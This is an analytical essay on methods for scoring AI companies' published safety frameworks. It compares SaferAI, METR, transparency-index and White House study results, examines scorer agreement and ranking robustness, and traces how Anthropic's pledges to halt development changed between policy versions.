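A safety framework can be firmly worded and still be poor, because it leaves out important things or describes measures that wouldn't work. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study would pass the yes/no indicator "Has the company published a safety framework?", but their frameworks scored between 8% and 34% on content. The indicator would therefore rate Cohere the same as Anthropic, whose framework scored four times as high.

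METR counted these same twelve companies in December 2025, in what appears to be the latest full count. They make up 60% of the twenty Seoul signatories, or 70% if the borderline documents from Samsung and IBM are included. At least one of the other six, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute assessed it in mid-2026.

A yes/no indicator for whether a framework exists also gives the same result after a company rewrites the framework. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and each would earn the same point. Anthropic's 34% applies only to version 2.2, and the company has published five versions since.

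### Counting what a framework contains

A yes/no scorer can also check whether a framework has particular parts. METR's overview lists nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development, and names the frameworks that include each one. METR doesn't turn this into a score, but treating each element as a yes/no indicator gives the totals below, shown next to SaferAI's scores for the same companies.

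| Company | Elements present, out of 9 | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The count is a fair guide to which frameworks are weakest. None of the six companies that lack an element scored above 18% with SaferAI. But six other companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, get full marks on the count, even though SaferAI scored Anthropic's framework almost twice as high as Microsoft's.

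A yes/no count can also miss a company removing something important. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattack skills. xAI published the final framework in August without those thresholds. The final text does refer to quantitative thresholds that xAI "may utilize", and METR still lists thresholds as present, so the count doesn't show the removal.

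### When "text generation" counts as a capability

The transparency index used to have a similar problem, since its first two editions could give a company credit for listing a capability as broad as "text generation". Every language model generates text, so a company that listed this told readers nothing specific about its model.

The 2025 fix was to require a list of the capabilities the company had specifically optimised for. A company can no longer get the point by describing language models in general, because it has to disclose a choice it made about this particular model.

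*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* tightened other indicators in the same way. Two old indicators required companies to describe the risks of their models. The new one requires a company to say which risks it considered while developing the model. Another requires it to show which safeguard is meant for which risk, so a reader can spot a risk that has no safeguard. The standard for whether outsiders can repeat a company's tests had also been unclear; the company must now release the code and the prompts.

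Companies often fail these stricter indicators even when they publish a lot. Most report many test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

A short answer can satisfy an indicator that names the exact information required. In 2024, several companies filled a gap by stating that they used no human labour to create training data, which takes only one sentence. The 2025 team also generally gave a point to companies whose contracts barred them from disclosing a figure, as long as they were clear about the obligation. This is more generous, because readers learn only why the figure is missing.

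Stricter wording makes scores harder to compare over time, and it improves only the disclosure. One of the 2025 indicators is "Are risk thresholds disclosed?", and a company can earn the point by disclosing a dangerously high threshold. That is reasonable in a transparency index, but the point doesn't imply approval of the threshold.

### One consortium, sixteen passes

In the White House study, all sixteen companies passed the indicator "forum or mechanism for information sharing" by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Only seven passed the stricter indicator, which requires that the forum share information on risks.

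| Indicator | Companies that passed, out of 16 | What the scorers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 | Membership of the consortium |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 | Sharing information that the company hadn't made public |
| The forum shares information on risks | 7 | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Shares information with governments | 2 | Agreements that give the US AI Safety Institute direct access to models |

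Wang and colleagues didn't automatically give consortium members the point for sharing information on risks, because it wasn't clear that members did this. They also didn't count membership as sharing with the government. A government agency had set up the consortium, but they found no evidence that companies gave the agency non-public information through it. Membership therefore earned one point instead of three.

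That point still had a large effect on scores for information sharing. The sixteen companies passed 34 of the 64 tests, and almost half of those passes came from joining the consortium. A company that joined and did nothing else would have scored 25%. The effect on a low total is just as large. Apple passed only four of the study's 30 indicators, and two of those were joining the consortium and reporting a model's capabilities, which every company passed. Wang and colleagues attribute the passes for reporting capabilities to market forces, since companies want customers to know what their models can do.

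The companies earned the point for the forum, because the White House text asks them to "establish or join" one and they had. An indicator that everyone passes raises every score without changing the ranking, so including it mostly harms readers who take the percentages at face value. It is also useful when paired with a stricter indicator, which here showed that nine companies belonged to a forum but gave the scorers no good evidence that it shared information on risks.

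However, even the stricter indicator relies largely on membership. The Frontier Model Forum is more plausibly a place where companies discuss risks, but membership doesn't show what a company has told the others. A company could attend every meeting, say nothing and still score the point. To detect this, a scorer would need evidence of what the company had shared, which is hard to get because the information is deliberately kept confidential.

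### A detailed plan can still be a bad one

A maturity scale would give a company little credit for membership alone and more for describing what it shares, with whom and how often. But a company can describe a bad practice in detail. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria assess whether a framework describes the required processes, not whether those processes are well designed. In their example, a company scores well because it defines its capability thresholds clearly, but it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

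Suppose two companies set thresholds for biological weapons. Company X will act once a model enables a novice to make and release a pandemic virus without any other help. It specifies the tests, how often it will run them, the result that triggers action and who makes the decision. Company Y will act once a model gives a novice meaningful help with making a known biological weapon, but it says little about testing. X might score 75% for its detail and Y 25%. Yet X's framework would allow it to release, without extra safeguards, a model that is very useful to a novice who has a little outside help.

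Real thresholds vary in similar ways. OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical risk applies when a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Magic's illustrative level applies when a non-expert with malicious intent could use the model to synthesise a viable pandemic agent, or an expert could use it to synthesise a novel threat. Magic's threshold for novices looks higher, since a model could help them a good deal before they could synthesise such an agent. Google DeepMind considers how much more harm, on a severe scale, people with low to medium resources could be expected to cause than in a world without generative AI.

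These three are hard to rank because they differ in who is being helped, the task and the point of comparison. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit. A company can therefore justify a quick model release while claiming to meet commitments similar to its competitors'.

SaferAI's approach makes bad design easier to find, because a company that followed it in writing would give critics something to check. SaferAI expects a company to pair each measurable level of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards, and to explain why meeting that standard would keep the remaining risk within what the company accepts. It also expects a safety margin in case dangerous capabilities appear unexpectedly. But Stelling and colleagues found that no company publishes estimates of how likely or severe its risk scenarios are, so outsiders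 can't work out how much risk a given threshold leaves.

Averaging adds to the problem. For a framework to prevent a disaster, the threshold has to be low enough, the tests have to detect that a model has reached it, the safeguards have to work, and the company's leaders have to apply them. If these steps succeed independently with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄, the chance that the whole framework works is:

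**P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄**

If the threshold has only a 10% chance of being low enough and the other three steps are certain to work, P is 10%, but the average of the four numbers is 77.5%. SaferAI's scores aren't probabilities, so it would be wrong to multiply them. But a weighted average treats a bad threshold as one weakness among many, even though it could make the company's good work on testing and safeguards irrelevant.

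### What a judgement of credibility needs

The A to F rubric covers bad design under its "credibility" criterion, which assesses whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Company X should do badly on this criterion, however thorough its document is. Alaga and colleagues warn that a framework with weak evidence behind it can create a false sense of security, which is a real danger with a document as thorough as X's.

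They suggest looking for a clear account of how the framework's parts would achieve this, empirical evidence from controlled experiments or case studies, and agreement among relevant experts.

To grade Company X's threshold this way, a grader would first have to trace how a person might use a model to make a biological weapon, and decide at which point the model's help becomes dangerous. The best evidence would probably be an experiment in which some novices attempt parts of the work with the model and others without it. Companies have done some work of this kind. For example, METR reports that Anthropic ran trials with novices when it evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The grader would also need to know how well the safeguards hold up against people trying to bypass them.

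Judging a document's quality takes knowledge of biology, model testing, security and how companies make decisions, and few people have all of it. Much of the evidence needed doesn't exist either. Alaga and colleagues note that safety frameworks are too new to have been studied much scientifically, and that findings from other industries may not apply to AI. They treat expert opinion as weaker than empirical evidence because experts may be biased and may disagree.

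Each of their three ways of applying the rubric addresses part of this difficulty. A survey is relatively cheap and can draw on a range of expertise. They would like more than 20 participants but doubt that graders could often recruit that many. A Delphi study adds discussion between the experts, but participants may follow the most prominent expert instead of the best argument. An audit seems the most promising way to judge thresholds and safeguards, since Stelling and colleagues say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards work as intended.

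Even with that access, a grader who gives a D for credibility has to defend a prediction about risks that may not have appeared yet. Graders will probably disagree more about such predictions than about whether a passage meets an item on SaferAI's checklist.

### Writing to the rubric

Once scorers publish their criteria, companies can write their documents to match, which is part of the purpose of scoring. For example, the scoring has worked if a company appoints a risk officer because SaferAI gave it 0% for not having one.

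A company can also change the document without changing anything else. The median company could triple its SaferAI score just by copying the best passages from its competitors' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public scores may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation. Alaga and colleagues worry about "safety washing", in which a company claims that its framework is better than it is.

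It is also easy to start writing a framework. METR publishes example frameworks, which it describes as illustrative and not as recommendations, and offers to support companies writing their own. This helps small companies without specialist staff, but a framework with all the usual headings will become weaker evidence that a company has thought hard about its risks.

Copied text carries some risk for the company, because California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks. The possible fine gives companies a reason not to promise annual audits they don't plan to hold. It does less to prevent badly chosen thresholds, because a company can fully comply with a threshold its models will never reach.

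Indicators that demand specific facts are harder to satisfy with borrowed text. A company can copy a competitor's paragraph about taking risks seriously, but if it copies the list of capabilities the competitor optimised for, it makes a false statement about its own model. A good writer can more easily raise a score on a maturity scale, because the scale rewards detail and structure. Credibility judgements should be the hardest to influence through writing alone, if the graders look for evidence outside the document. If they read only the framework, a fluent explanation may persuade them too.

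### G42's third place

Expert help may also explain why G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, placed third. SaferAI helped write its framework. The study discloses this in a short note but doesn't specify which parts SaferAI worked on.

SaferAI had a clear conflict of interest because it was judging a document it had helped to produce, using criteria from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-authored the study. Even a scrupulous scorer could read a familiar passage generously because they know what it was meant to say. The reviewers who checked the scores for consistency were also part of the study's team.

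But the result doesn't show that SaferAI favoured G42. If the criteria measure good risk management, good advice on it would raise any framework's score. G42's scores also aren't uniformly high. It scored 38% on governance, second only to Anthropic, partly because of a firm promise of annual external audits, but it was just one point above the median on both risk identification and risk analysis. If governance is excluded and the other three dimensions are weighted equally, G42 falls from third place to fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

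G42's text also lacks detail in places where one might expect an adviser to have asked for it. Its summary of thresholds refers to a model whose capabilities "could facilitate biological security threats", which could describe a very wide range of models. Another passage more specifically mentions enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon.

METR's list offers a limited outside check. METR includes G42 among the six companies whose frameworks have all nine elements, so G42's document seems more complete than many others. But the list records only whether each element is present, so it can't confirm that G42 deserves 24% when Google DeepMind gets 20%. Readers can use the published quotations and reasons to judge that gap themselves. A better check would be for scorers with no connection to SaferAI to rate the twelve frameworks again, ideally with the company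 names removed.

G42's third place does not show that it manages risk better than Meta or Google DeepMind, because SaferAI scored only the companies' documents. The safest reading is that a company can produce a relatively strong document with expert help, and that readers should give G42's exact rank less weight than the other companies' ranks.

### Absence, thin detail and bad design

The table below applies four tests to different versions of one company's risk threshold for biological weapons. The versions and scores are invented, but they follow the schemes' rules fairly closely.

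| What the framework contains | Yes/no: does it set a threshold? | Yes/no: does it name the capability, the test and the result that triggers action? | Maturity scale | Credibility grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | F |
| "We will act if a model becomes dangerous" | 1 | 0 | 10% | F |
| A detailed threshold, set far too high | 1 | 1 | 75% | E |
| A detailed threshold, set at a level that good evidence supports | 1 | 1 | 75% | B |

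Any of the four tests can detect a missing commitment. A simple yes/no indicator can't detect thin detail, because it gives full marks to a sentence with no substance. A yes/no indicator that names the exact information required fixes this. A maturity scale does too, and it can also give a half-finished threshold an intermediate score.

Only the credibility grade can distinguish a threshold that is far too high from a well-chosen one, and only if the graders have the evidence to judge them. Without that evidence, they might give both thresholds a C, or give the bad one a B because it is well explained.

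A yes/no index can't make that judgement, but it can press companies to publish the information needed to make it. One of the 2025 transparency indicators is whether a developer evaluates its safeguards and discloses their effect. Another is whether it releases the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat those tests. A company could meet both indicators and still have weak safeguards, but a specialist could then repeat the tests and find out.

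## How reliable and comparable are the scores?

Two people can read the same documents and still score a company differently. If they often do, a gap of a few points between companies means little.

In both yes/no schemes, two people scored every item before discussing it, and both teams published the share of items on which the two initial scores matched. The White House scorers agreed on 75.6% of items, according to Wang and colleagues. Agreement was higher in every edition of the transparency index. Bommasani and colleagues report 85.2% for 2023 and 85.3% for 2024, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports 89.4%.

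| Scheme | Items scored twice | Disagreements | Agreement rate | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.68 |
| Transparency index, 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | 0.70 |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 0.75 to 0.78 |
| White House study | 480 | 117 | 75.6% | 0.51 |

Across the index's three editions, clearer indicators seem to have improved agreement between scorers more than better-organised evidence did, although the set of companies also changed. In 2024 the team kept its indicators but asked companies to answer each one directly, partly because matching scattered public information to an indicator had required too much judgement. Agreement barely changed that year. It rose by four points in 2025, after the team rewrote most of the indicators, even though the team had to compile six of the thirteen reports itself.

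### Allowing for lucky agreement

Two scorers who decided every item by tossing a coin would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

**κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)**

Here *p*ₒ is the agreement rate and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The values in the table are estimated from the published averages, assuming that both scorers passed items at the average rate. In the White House study, that rate was 53.3%. By chance, both scorers would pass an item 28.4% of the time (0.533²) and both would fail it 21.8% of the time (0.467²), so they would agree on 50.2% of items. Their observed agreement was 75.6%, so kappa is (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502), or about 0.51. If both scorers had passed 40% or 60% of items, kappa would be 0.49.

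Kappa for the 2025 index ranges from 0.75 to 0.78 because companies' replies raised the average score after the initial scoring. The lower value uses the initial average of about 31, and the higher value uses the final average of 40.69.

Wang and colleagues describe their 75.6% as "substantial agreement". By a common convention, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 indicates substantial agreement, and one between 0.41 and 0.60 indicates moderate agreement. The estimated kappas put the index in the substantial range and the White House study in the moderate range.

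The kappa of 0.51 may overstate agreement on the indicators that were hard to judge. Twelve of the 30 White House indicators had one-sided results, with at least 14 of the 16 companies passing each of seven indicators and at most three passing each of the other five. If the scorers agreed on every item for those twelve, all 117 disagreements would fall on the other 18, where agreement would be 59% and kappa only about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the twelve include the vague clause on trust and safety teams, which probably caused some disagreement too.

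### How much do disagreements affect a company's total?

The White House scorers disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators for the average company. If neither scorer was generally stricter, most of these disagreements would cancel out, and their totals for a company would typically differ by two or three indicators, or 7 to 10 percentage points. If one scorer was always stricter, their totals would differ by about 24 percentage points.

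OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft passed 25, 24, 23 and 22 indicators, so other scorers could easily have ranked them in a different order. The gap between OpenAI and Apple, which passed four, is far too large to be explained by the choice of scorers.

The 2025 index's scorers disagreed on about 11 of 100 indicators per company. On the same assumption, their totals would typically differ by about three points. Each disagreement has less effect on the total because the index has over three times as many indicators.

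The published scores should be more reliable than either scorer's first attempt, because the teams discussed every disagreement. But each project's scorers belonged to the team that ran it, and they may have shared assumptions that the written criteria don't mention. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that future editions could use scorers from outside the research team. Their scores would better show whether others can reproduce the results.

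Two scorers can also agree and still be wrong if both are missing the same document. In 2025, companies' replies raised scores by almost ten points on average, about as much as if every initial disagreement had been settled in the company's favour.

Missing information also makes it harder to compare companies within an edition. The companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged about twice as many points as the others. Their lead was smaller, at 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as a model's terms of use. Part of the overall gap therefore probably comes from information that only the companies could supply.

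### Agreement on a graded scale

SaferAI's process didn't produce a comparable agreement rate, because its reviewers checked existing scores instead of scoring independently. Stelling and colleagues say they repeated the review until disagreements were minimal. This kind of review can catch mistakes and inconsistencies, but a reviewer who sees a score of 25% may accept it even if they would have chosen 50% on their own. To measure agreement, SaferAI would need a second researcher to score at least a sample of the criteria without seeing the first scores.

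Even then, its raw agreement rate would not be comparable with a yes/no scheme's, because chance agreement depends on the number of options. Two scorers choosing at random agree half the time with two options, but only 14% of the time with seven. Chance agreement is higher if they use some levels more than others. In SaferAI's results for risk identification, 52 of the 108 scores are 0%. Two scorers who chose at random, but used each level as often as SaferAI did, would agree on 32% of items.

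*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) shows how much the number of levels affects agreement. Two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating to 18, were one level apart on 11 and were further apart on one. The raw agreement rate was therefore 60%, which looks much worse than the transparency index's 85%.

A four-level scale has three possible pass marks, and a one-level disagreement changes the pass/fail result at only one of them. With the same ratings, assessors would agree on pass or fail about 85% of the time, averaged over the three marks. This would be higher than their agreement on exact levels only because pass/fail scoring hides most of their disagreements.

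This calculation can't show which format is more reliable, because people might judge differently if they had to answer yes or no from the start. A proper test would have the same people score the same documents in both formats, but the published rates come from different people scoring different material.

Many of the assessors' disagreements concerned controls that the documentation described but no separate evidence confirmed, such as a security scan that nothing forced developers to pass. After discussion, ambiguous cases got the lower score. Scorers of safety frameworks have the same difficulty distinguishing what a company intends from what it does.

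### Giving credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 0% and 10% as being just as serious as one between 0% and 100%. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

**κ_w = 1 − (Σ*d*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σ*d*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ)**

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first scorer puts at level *i* and the second at level *j*, *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the penalty for that disagreement, which ranges from 0 if the levels are the same to 1 if they are at opposite ends of the scale.

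Two scores that are one level apart on a seven-level scale get a penalty of 1/6 with linear penalties and 1/36 with quadratic ones, which square the fraction. For the same ratings of the 30 security controls, kappa was 0.58 with linear penalties and 0.73 with quadratic ones, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the scorers state which penalties they used. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), which proposes a five-level scale for scoring countries' AI rules, requires scorers to state their penalties and to calculate agreement before they discuss their differences.

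The 0.73 does not show that the assessors were more reliable than the White House scorers, whose estimated kappa was 0.51. It was calculated with quadratic penalties, which treat a small difference between two scores as mostly agreement, while two yes/no scores can only match or disagree completely.

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) measured how closely three experts agreed in their ratings for safety tests of AI in mental health. It used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when they hardly agree. The correlation was below 0.40, which counts as poor, for every factor they rated. For boundaries and ethical disclaimers, it was 0.087 for a single expert and 0.223 for the average of all three.

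The experts disagreed systematically because they had different views of what AI should do in mental health care. If the same is true of the AI Safety Index's experts, averaging their grades produces a compromise between different standards, though we can't tell from mental health raters how large the problem is for the Index.

### When averaging levels changes the order

Even when scorers agree on every level, a ranking can depend on the numbers assigned to the levels, as it did with the letter grades. The invented example below shows this for SaferAI's levels, with three equally weighted criteria.

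| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average in percent | Total if the levels count as 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10% | 10% | 25% | **15%** | 1 + 1 + 2 = **4** |
| Company B | 0% | 0% | 50% | **16.7%** | 0 + 0 + 3 = **3** |

Company B leads on SaferAI's percentages, but Company A leads if every step counts the same. In the percentages, the step from 25% to 50% counts two and a half times as much as the step from 0% to 10%.

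The same thing happens in SaferAI's actual results. On risk identification, xAI leads G42 by 22% to 17%. If the levels are instead scored from 0 to 6 in equal steps, with SaferAI's weights unchanged, G42 moves just ahead, averaging 1.36 to xAI's 1.34. G42 has several low scores that gain from equal steps, while xAI has three scores of 50% and almost nothing on the other six criteria. The top four companies stay in the same order, so the choice of numbers matters here mainly for companies with very different patterns of scores.

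### SaferAI's scores as pass or fail

Converting SaferAI's scores to pass or fail changes the ranking more. The table below shows the results for the nine risk identification criteria, with pass marks of 25% and 50%. The percentages in brackets use SaferAI's weights for the criteria.

| Company | SaferAI's graded score | Criteria passed at 25% | Criteria passed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 4 (64%) | 2 (40%) |
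| Anthropic | 26% | 6 (78%) | 2 (28%) |
| Meta | 23% | 5 (58%) | 2 (27%) |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 2 (36%) | 1 (20%) |
| xAI | 22% | 3 (44%) | 3 (44%) |
| G42 | 17% | 3 (48%) | 1 (8%) |
| Nvidia | 14% | 3 (38%) | 1 (2%) |
| Magic | 12% | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) |
| Amazon | 11% | 3 (30%) | 0 (0%) |
| Cohere | 7% | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| Microsoft | 7% | 2 (22%) | 1 (2%) |
| Naver | 7% | 1 (20%) | 0 (0%) |

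OpenAI leads on the graded scale, Anthropic leads with a pass mark of 25%, and xAI leads with a pass mark of 50%. Anthropic and xAI keep those leads with or without SaferAI's weights.

OpenAI has a high graded score because it did well on the two criteria with the most weight, which cover known risks and the reasons for leaving some out. Anthropic reached the 25% pass mark on six criteria, more than any other company, but scored exactly 25% on four of them. xAI scored 50% on three criteria and at most 10% on the rest.

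These pass/fail results are also sensitive to small disagreements between scorers. With a pass mark of 25%, 19 of the 34 passes are at exactly 25%, and with a pass mark of 50%, 12 of the 15 are at exactly 50%. A scorer who chose one level lower would turn any of these into a fail. If xAI had scored 25% instead of 50% for having third parties check its risk models, its weighted result at the higher pass mark would drop from 44% to 36%, and OpenAI would lead with 40%.

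A difference of one level can change the ranking on the graded scale too. Anthropic leads OpenAI by about one point in SaferAI's overall ranking. The criterion on covering known risks makes up 5% of the total, and Anthropic scored 50% on it. A score one level lower, 25%, would reduce Anthropic's total by 1.25 points and put OpenAI first. Anthropic's lead doesn't meet the standard in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, which advises against reading anything into a small difference until the scorers' agreement is known and the result has been shown to hold under other weights.

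Some comparisons don't depend on these choices. OpenAI scored at least as high as Google DeepMind on every risk identification criterion, so no pass mark, set of weights or numbering of the levels could put Google DeepMind ahead. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the 2025 transparency index is nearly as robust. The two companies got different results on 15 indicators, and Anthropic passed 13 of them. OpenAI could overtake it only if the other two, on rewards for finding flaws and on deleting users' data, counted for more than the 13 combined. Readers who want a dependable ranking can look for pairs like these, though many companies will remain unranked.

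### Has transparency declined?

The fall in the transparency index's average after 2024 looks less dramatic in a comparison of the same companies.

| Companies included | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55 | 49 |
| The six scored in all three years | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The overall average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only six. Much of the remaining drop came from changes in which companies were scored. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged 63 in that edition, while the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22. Chinese companies and xAI may well belong in the index, but a drop caused by adding them doesn't mean that any company became less open.

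The remaining six points are also hard to interpret, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and 36 were reworked versions of old ones, some of them stricter. Seven of the nine companies scored lower, which could reflect less disclosure, stricter indicators or both. The team also compiled the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own the year before.

The rise from 2023 to 2024 is easier to interpret because the indicators and pass marks stayed the same. But in 2024, companies' own reports could include unpublished facts. AI21 Labs gained 50 points with the same model, Jurassic-2. Its report made more information public, which is a real improvement in transparency, but the change in method probably explains much of the increase.

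Comparing companies within each edition avoids some of these problems. From 2024 to 2025, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, while Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Both companies wrote their own reports each year and faced the same new indicators, so a harder test can't explain why their scores moved in opposite directions. The new indicators may have suited IBM better, but a gap that grew from 4 points to 64 is strong evidence that the two companies' disclosures diverged. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

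The most direct evidence of decline is information that a company once disclosed and no longer does. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives several examples. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta stopped disclosing the number of chips it used and gave only their type and total hours of use. These changes don't depend on how anyone scored them, but the index's team chose them as examples, so they don't show how common such changes were.

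### What can SaferAI's two editions show?

SaferAI's scores also can't be compared directly across editions, because SaferAI changed both its scale and the documents it counts. Converting the old scores to percentages would fix only the difference in scale. A company that had described a practice in a research paper but not in its framework could lose credit without changing its practices, so a lower score in the later edition is weak evidence that its risk management got worse.

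SaferAI could make its scores comparable over time by scoring older frameworks against its current 65 criteria, ideally with scorers who don't know which version is newer. Stelling and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when companies updated their frameworks during the assessment. They rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency. Scores fell where xAI weakened its promise to notify law enforcement and where Google DeepMind weakened its promise to update its safety cases. These drops are therefore better evidence of change than any difference between the two editions.

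## What do both methods say about the same pledge?

In the Seoul commitments, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can bring its risks below their risk thresholds. The wording comes from the fourth of the eight paragraphs in AGORA's copy, and the UK government repeated the core of it in its press release.

The pledge covers development as well as deployment, so a company can't satisfy it by keeping a dangerous model for internal use. The company has to halt if it can't bring the risk below its threshold, and the pledge includes no other conditions, such as cost or competition. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can make a halt less likely by setting them high.

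Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful test of the two scoring methods because in May 2025 it included a fairly explicit promise to halt, which the company rewrote in February 2026.

### Two scoring sheets

Both sheets below are illustrations, and no scorer uses them. The first has five yes/no tests.

| Test | The framework earns a 1 if |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk thresholds | It names at least one level of danger or capability that calls for stronger protections |
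| 2. Halt to deployment | The company says it will withhold, delay or withdraw a model in at least one stated situation |
| 3. Halt to development | The company says it will stop or delay training in at least one stated situation |
| 4. Competitors | The promise to halt applies whatever other developers do |
| 5. Decision-maker | It names the person or body that decides |

Tests 2 and 3 deliberately have a low pass mark. If they required an unconditional promise, a company whose promise to halt depends on competitors would fail three tests for one weakness.

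The second sheet is a maturity scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Level description |
|---|---|
| 0 | Halting does not appear |
| 1 | Halting appears only as an option, as in "we may pause" |
| 2 | A firm promise to halt, but it covers only deployment or only development, or depends on something other than risk, such as competitors or cost |
| 3 | A firm promise to halt both if safeguards fall short, with important gaps |
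| 4 | As level 3, but with safeguards defined for every risk threshold and no important gaps |
| 5 | As level 4, plus a decision-maker independent of management and published conditions for restarting |

### The policy of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, paired each risk threshold with a set of required safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). For example, a model that crossed the threshold for helping novices with biological weapons needed ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

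The policy has a sequence of steps for a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards before they are ready:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer may approve interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers.
2. If interim measures aren't enough, Anthropic will withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. If the problem is security against theft, it will delete the model's weights.
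3. Anthropic will not train another model that is as capable or more so. If one in training reaches that point, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

This pledge passes the tests on thresholds, deployment, development and the decision-maker. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also read the old policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

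A footnote makes the test on competitors harder. If another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

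The footnote belongs to the clause on how Anthropic changes the policy, so until the company made such a change, the halt applied regardless of what its competitors did, which is a reason to give the point. A strict scorer could still give a 0, arguing that a company's promise already depends on its rivals if it reserves the right to lower its safeguards when one of them behaves badly.

On the maturity scale, version 2.2 fits level 3. The promise is firm and covers both deployment and development, but it has a large gap because the steps above deal only with ASL-3. Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into use for relevant models the same month, and said it planned to add details for the next set, ASL-4, in a future update. It did promise to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it, and a generous scorer might give it level 4 for this.

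### The policy after the rewrite

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and the automation of research. For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

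The promises to halt are now in an appendix on competitors, which has three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
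| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

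Neither of the first two rows covers the most worrying case, in which a careless competitor is as advanced as Anthropic. Anthropic then has no lead, and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures, so neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but this language is discretionary and would earn level 1 on its own.

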